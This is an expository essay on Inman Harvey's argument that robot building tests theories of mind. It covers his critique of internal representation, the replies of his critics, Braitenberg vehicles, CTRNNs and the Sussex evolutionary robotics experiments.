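# Inman Harvey's "Robotics: Philosophy of Mind Using a Screwdriver"

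## The essay, the view of mind it opposes, and the case for building robots

In his 2000 essay "Robotics: Philosophy of Mind using a Screwdriver", the roboticist Inman Harvey argues that anyone who designs a robot takes a position on what minds are, knowingly or not, and that building the robot tests that position. The essay is part of a long debate in cognitive science over whether thinking is a kind of computation. Harvey holds that it is not, and he and his colleagues tried to show this with working machines as well as arguments.

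Harvey worked in the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems Group at the University of Sussex. His field is evolutionary robotics, in which the designer breeds a robot's control system through repeated selection, inheritance and random variation instead of writing it by hand. On an old home page, Harvey listed his "pet hates", including "unthinking closet Platonists" and the careless use of words such as "internal representation" and "computation".

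In *Publications by Inman Harvey*, Harvey lists the essay at pages 207–230 of the third volume of *Evolutionary Robotics: From Intelligent Robots to Artificial Life*, which Takashi Gomi edited for AAI Books (Ontario, 2000). The University of Sussex repository's entry for *Robotics* instead gives pages 94–110 of a 2001 Springer volume. This looks like a cataloguing mistake, because Gomi edited both volumes under the same main title and Harvey lists a different paper in the Springer one, "Artificial Evolution: A Continuing SAGA". The repository has no copy of the essay's text, so the argument given here comes from Harvey's chapter *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* (2005), which uses the screwdriver phrase and sets out the position at length.

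### Classical AI and the Cartesian cut

Harvey opposes classical AI, which treats intelligence as computation over internal symbols. This view is also called cognitivism, computationalism or "good old-fashioned AI". The *Introductory Note* to a Springer volume on the theory of AI says that cognition, on this view, is "computation over representations", and so could take place in any computing system, natural or artificial. A representation is something that stands for something else, as a symbol in a program might stand for a door.

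Harvey traces the view to the "Cartesian cut", which treats the division between the mental and the physical as fundamental. He takes the label from Ronald Lemmen's 1998 Sussex thesis. Descartes thought mind and matter were separate substances that met in the pineal gland. Harvey concedes that few people now find this respectable, and that the label is perhaps unfair to Descartes. He mainly objects to a variant that he thinks most scientists accept without noticing, which holds that the world is a certain way independent of any observer and that the scientist's job is to look at it from outside.

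Harvey argues that a roboticist who thinks this way builds a robot that is itself "a little scientist-spectator". To cross a room, such a robot first turns its sensor readings into an internal model of where things are. It then uses the model to form a plan, and only then sends commands to its motors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who worked on a rival design, named this scheme the sense-model-plan-act architecture.

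The brain's part in the scheme is to compute the right outputs from the inputs. Harvey takes cognitivists to claim that something with the power of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. He suspects they have in mind something more ordinary, like a word processor, which waits for a keystroke, responds almost at once and then waits again. He also thinks the scheme depends on an imaginary manager who sits in a command post, interprets garbled messages from the sensors and issues orders. Computationalists usually deny believing in such an inner person, and reply that a program can divide the manager's job into smaller jobs until each one is purely mechanical.

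The link between the Cartesian cut and the robot design that supposedly follows from it is also weak. An engineer can reject dualism and still give a robot a map because maps are useful, or believe in an observer-independent world and build a robot without one. Harvey's history may explain why the sense-model-plan-act design seemed natural to its inventors, but a design with dubious origins can still work.

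Harvey argues more directly that even if someone wrote a program that predicted a small creature's actions, it would not follow that the creature or its brain was consulting an equivalent program. An astronomer runs an algorithm to predict the next eclipse of the moon, but the sun, earth and moon run no algorithm as they move. Likewise, a cook follows a recipe, but the ingredients do not. Predicting the creature's next move is a problem for the person studying it, just as dating the eclipse is a problem for the astronomer.

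The example shows that being able to compute what a system will do doesn't mean the system itself computes. But a computationalist does not need that inference. The moon has no task and cannot get an eclipse wrong, whereas an animal leaping for a branch can misjudge the distance. A computationalist will argue that something in the animal's nervous system must keep track of the distance for the leap to succeed.

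Harvey's chapter includes an example that helps the opposing view. Some sun-seeking flowers turn overnight to face the expected dawn, and when the direction of sunrise changes, some plants learn the new one in a couple of days. Unlike the sun, the flower faces the problem of where the sun will rise. Harvey could answer that the flower copes through physical processes that need not be described as calculation. He may be right, but the eclipse example does not show this. Settling the question would require knowing when a physical process counts as a calculation, and then looking closely at the flower.

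### The case for building robots

Harvey proposes to get past this kind of stalemate by building robots. He starts from the claim that "there is no philosophy-free approach to robot design". A designer has to decide what goes between the sensors and the motors, and that decision reflects a view of what intelligent action requires, often one the designer absorbed in training and never examined. Harvey made the same point in an interview for the *Talking Robots* podcast, according to Brain Science Podcast's *How Philosophy of Mind Influences Artificial Intelligence*.

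This is plausible, but it commits the designer to less than Harvey suggests. Someone who builds warehouse robots may install a map because maps work in warehouses, and have no opinion about animals. Harvey calls a working robot "a puppet displaying the philosophical stance of its creators", but people with quite different stances could have built the same robot. He also accepts that the computational approach has been enormously successful in producing tools for people to use, but denies that it suits autonomous robots. That is an engineering judgement from 2005, and later robots could show it to be wrong.

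He then compares robots with thought experiments, in which a philosopher can stipulate how an imagined creature behaves and a careless assumption may go unnoticed for years. A robot built on such an assumption may drive into the wall. Harvey says his group's experiments "can fail", and he regards this as the crucial test for philosophy of mind with a screwdriver.

When a robot fails, it is hard to know whether the philosophy of mind behind it is at fault. In 2001 and 2002 Harvey helped to build a six-legged walking robot large enough to carry a person, partly to demonstrate the approach to walking that he favoured. The prototype weighed 330 kilograms, which Harvey reckoned was about 100 too many, and it went to Nottingham Trent University to be rebuilt in lighter materials. The extra weight was not evidence against his theory of walking. In another example from the chapter, a designer who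 wants a robot to cross a crowded floor might score candidates by how far they travel, and artificial evolution will then tend to produce robots that whirl around in tight circles. The bad assumption here concerns scoring and has little to do with minds. Any robot built to test a philosophy of mind also depends on motors, batteries and many decisions of detail, and a classical AI researcher whose robot fails can blame these too.

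Success is more informative than failure. If someone claims that foresight requires some ingredient beyond ordinary physical mechanism, a single machine that shows foresight without that ingredient refutes the claim. Harvey calls such a machine an existence proof, a working example that shows the listed parts are enough, "with nothing up our sleeves". The logic is sound, but it leaves open whether a given robot really has the ability and really lacks the ingredient.

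*Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?* (2009), by Phil Husbands, defends the method with an early example, Grey Walter's tortoises. Husbands is a Sussex colleague and frequent co-author of Harvey's, so he has a stake in it. In 1950 Walter described three-wheeled robots with a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two artificial neurons made from electronic valves. The prevailing opinion was that complex behaviour required large numbers of neurons, but Walter's pair of robots behaved in surprisingly intricate ways as they reacted to light and to each other. The missing ingredient here was a large number of neurons, and its absence was indisputable because anyone could count them.

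Harvey insists that a robot's list of parts must contain no mental terms, just as one can specify a clock by its pendulum, weights and cogs without mentioning timekeeping. Otherwise the designer assumes what the robot was supposed to explain. He compares this mistake to the Beatrix Potter story in which lettuce makes rabbits sleepy because it is "soporific".

A complete list of a robot's physical parts is enough to answer a vitalist, who thinks that life or mind needs some non-physical extra, but not classical AI, whose preferred ingredient is a way of organising parts, such as an internal model or a planner. Harvey says that with artificial creatures "we know exactly what is and is not there", but also that an evolved nervous system is usually opaque, and perhaps impossible to analyse. Both can be true, since one can know every component of a network and have little idea how it works. The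 claim that the network contains no model of the world therefore depends on analysis, which he reports typically finds no planning module and no obvious internal representations. It also depends on what "representation" means, and Harvey's strict definition requires one party to use the thing to refer to something for another.

A computationalist could also reply that the robot was computing all along, since in many of the Sussex experiments its neural network was a simulation running on a computer. Harvey can answer with the eclipse example that the computer stands in for a physical circuit, as the astronomer's computer stands in for the moon. The parallel is imperfect, because the simulated network drives the robot, whereas the astronomer's computer does not move the moon.

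Somebody also has to judge that the behaviour really is X, so an existence proof persuades only those who already accept the test for X. Harvey's list of abilities that an artificial creature might demonstrate includes learning, memory, desire, fear and the use of language. Learning has fairly clear behavioural tests, but a person who thinks that fear has to be felt will watch a robot flee and deny that it is afraid. Walter wrote that his tortoises gave "an eerie impression of purposefulness, independence and spontaneity". Husbands reports that the hard-line empiricists of the day disagreed, but that the claim convinced enough other scientists for the tortoises to have a lasting influence.

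### Invented animals and real ones

Harvey grants that a mechanism that produces a behaviour in a robot need not be the one that humans or animals use. This is the central problem for the biologist Barbara Webb, who uses robots to study animal behaviour.

Webb (2000), in *What does robotics offer animal behavior*, discussed a robot cricket that finds a male by his song and a "robolobster" that follows an underwater chemical plume to its source. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, argued that a physical model can have significant advantages, and that a model should match and predict its target's behaviour. In *Animals Versus Animats* (2009), she objected to the animat, an artificial creature that copies no particular species, rather than to building physical models. If work on animats is to matter to biology, she wrote in a passage that Bullock (2009) quotes,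 "ultimately some claim about the physical mechanisms of real animals must be asserted". She suspected that inventing an animal was often a convenient way to put off empirical testing indefinitely. William Bechtel agreed with her in *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*. He argued that if several mechanisms can yield the same behaviour, a modeller who checks only the behaviour may well describe one that no real organism uses.

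Harvey's "Tool-makers versus tool-users: Division of Labour" (pp. 313–316) came out in the same issue of the journal *Adaptive Behavior* as Webb's article. It is almost certainly a reply to her, because it is followed by *Let Animats Live!* (2009), which is a comment on Webb, and then by Husbands's reply to her. Judging by its title, it may defend an arrangement in which some researchers develop methods and others apply them to animals.

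Husbands complained that Webb had given existence proofs "short shrift". He also offered a case from his own work in which an abstract model led to a discovery. In 2000 he and two colleagues used made-up neurons to model how nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain, spreads from its sources. The paper caught the attention of experimenters who were puzzled by meshes of very fine nitric-oxide-producing fibres they had seen in real brains, since such thin fibres should signal poorly. A second model, in 2005, showed how many weak fibres could together produce a strong signal. By 2008 experimenters had found evidence of this cooperation.

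This example makes a good case for abstract models, though it also gives Webb some support, because the model's parameters came partly from real data and the puzzle behind the second round came from real tissue. Husbands agrees that modellers should usually work toward empirical grounding. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, took a similar middle position, that copying a specific animal is one of many ways to achieve biological relevance.

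Considering what each robot is for resolves much of the disagreement. Webb wants to know how crickets find their mates. Harvey wants to know whether anything could behave in a certain way without a supposedly essential ingredient, and he can answer that with a robot that resembles no animal. His robots therefore challenge the claim that brains *must* contain internal models, but not a neuroscientist's claim, based on evidence from animals, that brains *do* contain them.

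In *Robotics, Biological Grounding and the Fregean Tradition*, Hooijmans and Keijzer raise a more basic doubt about whether robots, or which kinds of robot, are suitable for studying cognition. Researchers turned to robots after coming to see action and agency as the core of cognition. But the only embodied agents in nature are organisms, which have many characteristics that robots lack and behaved in far more sophisticated ways than any robot of the time.

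A computationalist can dismiss this, since on the classical view the material does not matter. Harvey cannot dismiss it as easily, because he holds that terms like "goal" and "desire" properly apply to living creatures, whose primary goal is survival, and should be extended to artificial ones only with caution. A robot that steers toward a lamp does not need the light to live. If that difference matters, the robot does something that resembles seeking, and its success does not show what seeking itself requires.

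## Representation as something used by one party to refer for another

Harvey's claim that evolved robots can do without internal representations depends on how he defines "representation". In his definition, "P is used by Q to represent R to S", where P is a symbol, Q is the person who uses it, R is the object Q refers to, and S is the person Q addresses. When a mapmaker prints a blue line to show hikers where a river runs, the line is P, the mapmaker is Q, the river is R and the hikers are S. Q and S can be the same person, as when someone writes their own shopping list.

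Harvey used the formula in *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992) to criticise connectionism, the study of artificial neural networks, and reused most of the passage in his 2005 chapter. He also lists a conference paper, "Misrepresentations" (2008), and an article, "Circular causation, circular cognition: a tour around some common confusions" (2019), which, judging by their titles, continue the argument.

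### Users, conventions and homunculi

People usually leave Q and S out because everyone involved already shares the conventions. Mathematicians, the extreme case, agree so fully on what their symbols mean that a symbol can seem to stand for its object by itself. Harvey thinks this makes it easy to forget that the meaning depends on the agreement.

Harvey illustrates the point with gestures for beckoning. A European or American may hold up a forefinger and bend the tip, whereas a Turk flaps a downturned hand. Either gesture works only among people who know it, and can mean something else elsewhere. Harvey concludes that anyone who talks about a representation should be able to name its users and suggest how the convention arose. He assumes here that representation belongs to the "linguistic domain", which his critics dispute.

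Suppose a neuroscientist says that a group of brain cells represents a door. The neuroscientist may be using the cells' activity to tell colleagues what the animal has seen, in which case Q is the neuroscientist and S is the colleagues. But usually the claim is that the activity represents the door to the animal, or to another part of its brain. That part must then read a symbol as a person would, so the explanation now includes small inner persons, or homunculi.

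Harvey accepts explanations that use homunculi, or imagined little people, except when they are meant to show how physical parts give rise to a mind. Those explanations fail because the little people already have minds. He considers it perfectly acceptable to explain central heating by comparing the thermostat to a little person who checks the temperature and passes a message to a little manager, who orders the boiler on. He gave a 2011 lecture on representation titled "Metaphorical homunculi: we don't really have little men inside our heads", according to Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014).

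### From program variables to neural networks

A programmer who names a variable `pop_size` uses it to represent the size of a population to herself and to anyone else who uses the program. Other variables do internal jobs, such as counting how many times a loop has run. Harvey thinks programmers picture these jobs as the work of homunculi, who use the variables to represent things to one another. This does little harm, since the program listing shows where each variable came from.

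A neural network usually has no such listing. It consists of nodes with varying levels of activation, weighted connections between them, and rules for updating the activations. A researcher can decide what the input and output nodes represent, just as the programmer did with `pop_size`, but nobody has assigned meanings to the hidden nodes in between. Harvey compares researchers who search those nodes for meanings to people who read the future in a sacrificed chicken's innards.

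Harvey allows one principled way to talk about internal representations. An observer can divide the network into modules and treat the signals between them as messages that one module (Q) uses to represent something to another (S). But an observer can usually divide the same network in many ways.

In an invented example, four nodes control a robot as it approaches a lamp. Node 1 registers the present brightness. Node 2 receives node 1's value after a delay, so it holds the brightness of a moment ago. Node 3 subtracts node 2's value from node 1's, and node 4 sets the motor's speed to node 3's value. If the brightness has just risen from 5 to 7, the four activations are 7, 5, 2 and 2. One observer separates node 4 from the rest, and another separates nodes 1 and 2 from nodes 3 and 4.

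| | Node 4 separate from the rest | Nodes 1 and 2 separate from 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| P (symbol) | Activation of node 3 | Activations of nodes 1 and 2 |
| Q (user) | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Nodes 1 and 2 |
| R (object) | The change in brightness | The brightness now and a moment ago |
| S (audience) | Node 4 | Nodes 3 and 4 |

Both columns describe the same robot. One observer treats node 3's activation as a message about the change in brightness, while the other treats it as a step in the receiving module's own processing that represents nothing to anybody. Harvey concludes that saying a network contains internal representations is at best shorthand for proposing some such division.

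### The argument and its critics

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A representation needs someone to use it and someone to use it for.
2. What it stands for depends on a convention between them.
3. A brain or network contains no people, so its parts have to fill both roles.
4. Which parts fill which role depends on how an observer divides the network.
5. Therefore a network contains internal representations only relative to an observer's division.

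Critics can reject Harvey's premise that representation requires a user. In 1992 he challenged anyone with different criteria for representation to state them, though he admitted the danger of claiming that he alone was right. In the 2005 chapter he still knew of no well-defined alternative, but Markman and Dietrich had already supplied one in *In Defense of Representation* (2000).

They call it a mediating state, an internal state that carries information which a system uses in pursuing its goals. Their definition has four conditions. The system has changing internal states, including goal states. Its environment also changes. Information flows both ways between the system and its environment. Finally, processes inside the system act on and respond to its internal states in ways that let it satisfy its goals. The last condition is meant to exclude states like a sunburn, which carries information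 about time spent in the sun but doesn't guide anything.

Markman and Dietrich's main example is also a thermostat. A metal strip bends as the room's temperature changes, and the bending controls the heater. Physics links the strip to the temperature, so the link doesn't depend on a convention or on a little person reading the strip. By this definition, node 3 in the invented robot is a mediating state, as are nodes 1 and 2, wherever an observer draws the line, provided that reaching the lamp counts as one of the robot's goals.

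Markman and Dietrich think that, by this definition, Rodney Brooks's robots seem to have rudimentary mediating states, although Brooks called one of his papers "Intelligence without representation". Most AI programs of the time lacked mediating states because their internal states did not correspond to anything outside the programs. Markman and Dietrich would therefore rather ask which further properties a mediating state needs for a given task, such as whether it lasts, is abstract, or has parts that combine like words in a sentence.

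Harvey's chapter contains material for a reply concerning what a mediating state is *about*. Markman and Dietrich start from the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition of information. It says that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. This leaves no room for mistakes, such as taking a pile of clothes in a dark bedroom for a dog, so they apply the strict standard only to low-level features. If D* is the set of active features that normally indicate a dog, and E* is the set of environmental conditions that activated them, then Prob[E* | D*] = 1. The brain builds the judgement "dog" on those features, and that judgement is reliable but can be wrong.

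The certainty is trivial, because E* is whatever set the features off. In Harvey's example, an infra-red sensor's voltage depends on the distance to the nearest object, but also on the ambient light and the object's material, so he warns designers against labelling it "distance-to-wall". By Markman and Dietrich's standard, the voltage carries information with certainty only about some combination of these conditions. They acknowledge that they are not explaining how internal states come to have meanings. They make Harvey's first premise optional by showing that a state can carry information and guide behaviour without a user, but they don't show that such a state stands for one thing in particular.

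Markman and Dietrich's use of "goals" is also open to challenge, since Harvey reserves that term mainly for living creatures. If someone holds a match under a thermostat in a freezing room, the heater shuts off. They call this an error, but it is one only to the people who wanted the room warm.

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, looks for a kind of error that a creature can detect for itself. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* summarises his view that representation arose when living things began to relate to possible as well as actual interactions with their surroundings. On his account, a creature anticipates what will happen if it acts in a certain way, and its anticipation presupposes something about the surroundings. When the presupposition is false, the creature can detect and correct the mistake. The four-node robot does not do this. It would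 come closer if it had a fifth node that anticipated brighter light after each left turn and turned the robot back whenever the light failed to brighten.

Like Harvey, Bickhard thinks the traditional view leads to homunculi and an infinite regress, and in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* he argues that the usual approach to representation is logically incoherent. He also regards representing as something a creature does, and writes that "we do not have or perceive mental representations". Harvey could accept most of this as a description, in mentalese, of how a whole creature behaves. But Bickhard's view counts against Harvey's second premise, because an anticipation can turn out false without any community having agreed on what it means.

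The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio give a different argument for inner stand-ins in "Doing without Representing?" (1994). They grant that an agent may need no stand-in for something it can sense throughout a task. But they argue that other problems are "representation-hungry" because the agent's senses cannot supply what it needs at that moment, so something inside it has to stand in. The agent may have to deal with something absent or imaginary, or pick out things that share an abstract property but no simple physical one, such as all the valuable objects in a room.

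Harvey has a good answer for humans. He thinks language came before thinking, and that language lets people reason about situations that are not present and, through mathematics and logic, about whole classes of events. On this account, people do use symbols for the hard cases, and the symbols fit his formula, with the thinker as both Q and S.

Animals without language are a harder case for Harvey. A jay that returns to buried food must carry some lasting effect of having buried it, and that effect must vary with the place. Harvey can accept this effect and deny that it is a symbol. Node 2 in the invented robot is a simple example of such an effect, since it holds a brightness that has already gone. But Clark and Toribio require only an inner state that guides behaviour when the thing itself is absent, not a symbol in Harvey's sense, so their disagreement with him about the jay may be mainly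 about terminology. The robots do not yet help Harvey with abstract properties, because he says himself that they show adaptive behaviour, which only looks reasoned, and not the explicit reasoning of humans.

The claim that inner representations require homunculi still has supporters. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* uses it against forward models, which are supposed to predict the sensations that a movement will cause. It argues that something in the nervous system would have to interpret the prediction and decide what to do about it, and that this interpreter would need an interpreter of its own, and so on without end.

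*Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* accepts that a representation has to be an input to something. A word sealed inside an opaque block that nobody can open without destroying the word represents nothing. But the paper denies that a regress follows, because a regress threatens only if every receiver must understand what it receives. In the four-node robot, node 4 receives node 3's activation and the motor speeds up, without node 4 needing to understand that the activation has to do with light. Harvey seems to concede this when he allows whole layers of a network to serve as Q and S, since a layer, like a thermostat, is not a person. His argument then rests mostly on the observer's choice of how to divide the network.

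An opponent can say that some divisions are better than others. Harvey considers one test, that a good division leaves many connections inside the modules and few between them. In the invented network, separating node 4 cuts one connection and leaves three, while separating nodes 1 and 2 from nodes 3 and 4 cuts two and leaves two, so the first division is better by this test. Harvey answers that researchers most often divide networks into layers, which usually fail the test. His answer is a fair criticism of the researchers, but it gives no reason to doubt the test.

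The two columns of the table are also compatible, just as it can be true both that a kitchen sends meals to a dining room and that a cook hands plates to a waiter. The observer chooses which boundary to talk about, but can then test by experiment what crosses it and what difference that makes. If an engineer held node 3 at zero, the robot would stop responding to the lamp, regardless of what anyone thought about modules.

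Harvey makes a stronger case when he suggests that some networks have no good boundaries at all. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between problems that can be broken into parts and solved by an algorithm, and problems that can be solved only by many processes acting at once. In the second kind, the simplest description of the interaction is the interaction itself. Harvey argued in 1992 that parts of the brain may work this way. His evidence was that in the primate visual system, many more fibres run back from the visual cortex to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station, than run forward to it from the retina. This counts against the view that vision is a one-way series of messages from the eye inward. But two-way connections alone don't rule out messages, since two people in conversation also send signals both ways.

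### Misuse of the word, and what is in the brain

Harvey's argument can support the claim that cognitive scientists misuse the word "representation", or the quite different claim that brains contain nothing that deserves the name.

Harvey makes a reasonable case for the first. A researcher who says that a network represents a door, but can't say which part uses the door signal or how, has not said much. But Markman and Dietrich use the word "representation" carefully without following his formula, so he should object to vague uses of the word, not to every use that leaves out Q and S.

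The formula gives the second claim almost no support. If anything, it makes internal representations too easy to find, because an observer can divide any network into modules and call the signals between them representations. Harvey accepted this in 1992 but said that whether doing so is useful is a separate question. He answered no to his own question, "Are Representations Needed?", because nothing guarantees in advance that every part of the brain divides into suitable modules. He left it to experiments to decide whether talk of representations might be useful in some cases, and he did not deny that parts of the human brain might usefully be interpreted as computing.

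Harvey's later report that evolved robots have no obvious internal representations is therefore best understood as an experimental finding that their networks did not divide neatly into parts that pass messages about the world. This counts against the classical AI expectation of a separate world model feeding a separate planner, but not against Markman and Dietrich, because their mediating states can exist in a network with no modules.

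## Intentional behaviour as a property of the robot and its surroundings

Harvey argues that an evolved robot's movements can be a search for a target even if the robot contains no model of that target. The search consists in how the robot and its surroundings affect each other over time. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for being about something or directed at something, as searches, beliefs and fears are. On this view, the robot's intentionality belongs to the robot and its surroundings together, not to any single part of the robot, such as a component of its brain.

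### Two languages

Harvey distinguishes two ways of describing a person, an animal or a robot. Doctors and robot engineers describe the physical parts, in terms such as voltages and chemical concentrations. People who watch the whole creature usually speak what he calls mentalese, the vocabulary of goals, beliefs and desires. He accepts both languages but does not mix them, so he bars mental terms from a robot's list of parts. For example, an engineer may say that a robot is looking for the door, but not that one of its circuits is looking for it.

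*In Praise of Evolution and Opacity* (2009) compares the two languages to the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing that can look like a cube seen from above or from below, but never both at once. Harvey thinks classical AI's big mistake was to assume that the structure of the brain resembles the structure of the person's behaviour. This reminds him of phrenology, the old practice of reading character from bumps on the skull.

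Harvey gives the example of a clock, which can run fast even though neither any single cog nor all the cogs together are in a state of running fast. The clock's physical state at one instant is a list of values, such as the angle and speed of the pendulum and of each cog. One couldn't tell from this list alone whether the clock was fast, because that requires comparing it with another timekeeper at two different moments. How fast the clock runs also depends on its surroundings. A pendulum clock that keeps good time at sea level loses time on a high mountain, where gravity is weaker, although its parts are the same.

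A belief or a fear also lasts, whereas the list of values that describes a brain changes constantly. Identity theorists, who hold that mental states are brain states, can reply that some module of the brain keeps a stable pattern while the fear lasts. Harvey would call this a range of possible states of one part of the brain, not a brain state.

So far this is mostly a dispute about the word "state". A lake can stay frozen all winter although its molecules never stop moving, and an identity theorist can say that fear is a physical state in the same sense. Harvey also makes a more substantial claim, that some robots display mental states without any such stable pattern in their artificial brains. An explanation of what these robots do has to include their surroundings.

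### Where the seeking is in Braitenberg's vehicle

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simple toy vehicles that behave as if they had wants. In the version Harvey uses, two light sensors at the front each control the wheel on the opposite side. Both wheels turn slowly in the dark, and more light on a sensor speeds up the wheel it controls.

Suppose the speed of each wheel is 1 plus 2 times the light on the opposite sensor. A lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor receives 0.6 and the right sensor 0.4. The right wheel then runs at 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 and the left wheel at 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Because the right wheel is faster, the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. When the lamp is straight ahead, both sensors receive the same light and the vehicle drives straight. If someone carries the lamp to the right, the vehicle turns right and follows it.

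This description includes no goal, yet anyone watching would say the vehicle seeks light. The wiring is part of the reason. If each sensor controlled the wheel on its own side, the left wheel would run at 2.2 and the right at 1.8, and the vehicle would turn away from the lamp.

But the wiring alone isn't enough to make a vehicle approach a lamp. Suppose a second vehicle had the same wiring but carried a lamp fixed to its own front left corner, so that its sensors always received 0.6 and 0.4. At a given instant its sensor readings and wheel speeds could match those of the first vehicle, but it would drive in circles for ever. The first vehicle approaches its lamp because each turn changes the light on its sensors, and that changes how it steers.

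This supports Harvey's view of seeking as an activity, but it may not support the same view of wanting. Sugar is soluble even in a dry jar, though it needs water to dissolve. Similarly, an identity theorist could say that the crossed wires are the vehicle's desire for light even when the room is dark.

### Dynamical systems and how to evolve them

A dynamical system is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its rate of change from the current values of all the variables. The vehicle and its lamp form a dynamical system whose variables are the vehicle's position and heading. Harvey also treats a nervous system as a dynamical system, with its sensory inputs and motor outputs among the variables.

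One of his group's favourite controllers was the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that signals can travel round in loops. In the standard form, each node *i* follows this equation:

τᵢ × dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

- yᵢ is the node's activation, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change.
- τᵢ is a time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the node responds.
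- −yᵢ is a leak that pulls the activation back towards zero.
- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from node *j* to node *i*, and Σⱼ adds up the signals from all the nodes.
- θⱼ is a bias, which makes node *j* easier or harder to excite.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps each node's signal between 0 and 1.
- Iᵢ is any input from the sensors.

If a node has a time constant of 2 seconds, an activation of 0, no connections and a steady input of 1, its activation starts to rise at (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 per second. The rate falls to 0.25 per second by the time the activation reaches 0.5, and keeps falling as the activation approaches 1. If the input stops, the activation fades gradually, so it still depends on what the sensors received a few seconds earlier.

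Harvey cites a 1993 proof by Funahashi and Nakamura that a CTRNN with enough nodes can approximate any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. CTRNNs are therefore so flexible that choosing one doesn't rule out an internal model or a planner. A large enough CTRNN could approximate the circuits of an ordinary computer, since those are physical systems too. Someone has to examine the finished network to find out what it does.

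Cliff, Harvey and Husbands argued in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* that designing networks by hand is likely to become prohibitively difficult as the networks grow more complex. The group evolved its networks partly for this reason. Harvey also wanted to keep the designer's preconceptions to a minimum.

The procedure usually starts with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, which serve as artificial DNA. A fixed rule translates each string into a network. The string can be a blueprint that specifies every connection, or more like a recipe that guides how the network develops. The experimenter tests a robot with each network and scores its behaviour. Higher-scoring strings are more likely to become parents. Their offspring combine pieces of the parents' strings, with a few random changes, and the cycle repeats. The robot never receives its score, so a later generation does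 better only if it has inherited a better network.

Robots scored by distance travelled whirl in tight circles, so the designer needs to choose the scoring rule carefully. A robot moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 12 metres in a minute whether it crosses the room or circles one spot, and circling avoids obstacles. Harvey's remedy is to give more credit for fairly straight movement.

### The robot that approached a triangle

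Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved a robot that approached a white triangle but not a white rectangle. The robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres across that hung from an overhead frame. Motors on the frame moved it around a dark arena as if it had two wheels. Its camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, but its control network received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the image. The size and position of these patches evolved along with the network.

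The network ran on a personal computer and was simpler than a CTRNN. Each node added up its inputs and a little random noise, halved the total and kept the result between 0 and 1. Some connections could also veto a node, which cut its output to zero.

The researchers used populations of 30 and began with an easier task, approaching a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The researchers then watched a random population, picked one robot that behaved in a vaguely interesting way and filled the next population with its clones. Robots that could find the wide strip appeared in fewer than ten generations. Starting from a population evolved on that task, robots that could find a target 22 centimetres wide evolved within six more generations.

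The triangle experiment continued from there. The researchers fixed a triangle and a rectangle to one wall, each 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 centimetres high, and started the robot from four positions near the opposite wall. They measured its position at regular intervals and gave it points for getting closer to the triangle, tripling the points within a set distance. The robot lost points for coming within the same distance of the rectangle.

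Each generation took an hour and a half to test. After about 15 generations, or roughly a day of testing, some robots approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. The best one behaved similarly when started from many other places near the far wall.

Harvey and colleagues then worked out how its network did this. It used only two of the three patches:

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | What the robot does |
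|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Turns on the spot |
| Bright | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Bright | Turns |
| Dark | Bright | Drives straight |

The robot turns until patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark, which can happen at the edge of either shape. If it drives towards the rectangle, the shape soon fills both patches and the robot turns away, towards the triangle. The triangle can also brighten patch 1 as the robot gets closer, but the patches are placed so that a slight turn darkens patch 1 again, and the robot continues on almost the same path.

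This is good evidence for Harvey's view. The difference between the shapes appears only as the robot moves. The robot cannot identify the shape it is facing from a single view, and no node's output indicates "triangle".

It is hard to say exactly what the robot is seeking. It drives towards whatever keeps patch 2 bright and patch 1 dark, so another white shape with a suitable slanting edge would presumably attract it too. In the narrow-target experiment, one controller that had evolved with a stationary target followed a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena. Others chased spots of reflected light on the walls when they started from new positions. All had evolved to approach the same piece of paper, and the differences in what they were seeking appeared only when their surroundings changed.

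The controller that followed the cylinder also shows why Harvey distrusts labels. A software error had switched off the touch sensors, and one of the touch inputs was producing random noise instead. The circuit that turned the robot on the spot when it saw nothing bright had evolved to use this noise. Anyone who trusted the label "touch" would have misunderstood the circuit.

### Robots that adapt, learn and cooperate

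Other experiments from the group went beyond approaching a target. People who wear glasses that turn the world upside down can get around normally again after some weeks, and Ezequiel Di Paolo reproduced something similar in a robot in 2000. Swapping the two sensors on Braitenberg's vehicle would make it steer away from light permanently, whereas Di Paolo's robot recovered from a comparable change. In his title, he attributes this to "homeostatic adaptation", homeostasis being the process of keeping internal conditions within limits. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, counts such work as a sign of growing interest in how bodies regulate themselves.

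Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Harvey (2003) evolved a robot that had to learn how a landmark related to its goal, and to relearn this when the relation changed without warning. Harvey's list of publications includes an earlier paper by the same three, "Evolving fixed-weight networks for learning robots". In a fixed-weight network the connection strengths stay the same throughout a robot's life, so whatever the robot learns must lie in its changing activations and its situation, not in the connections, where many people would look first.

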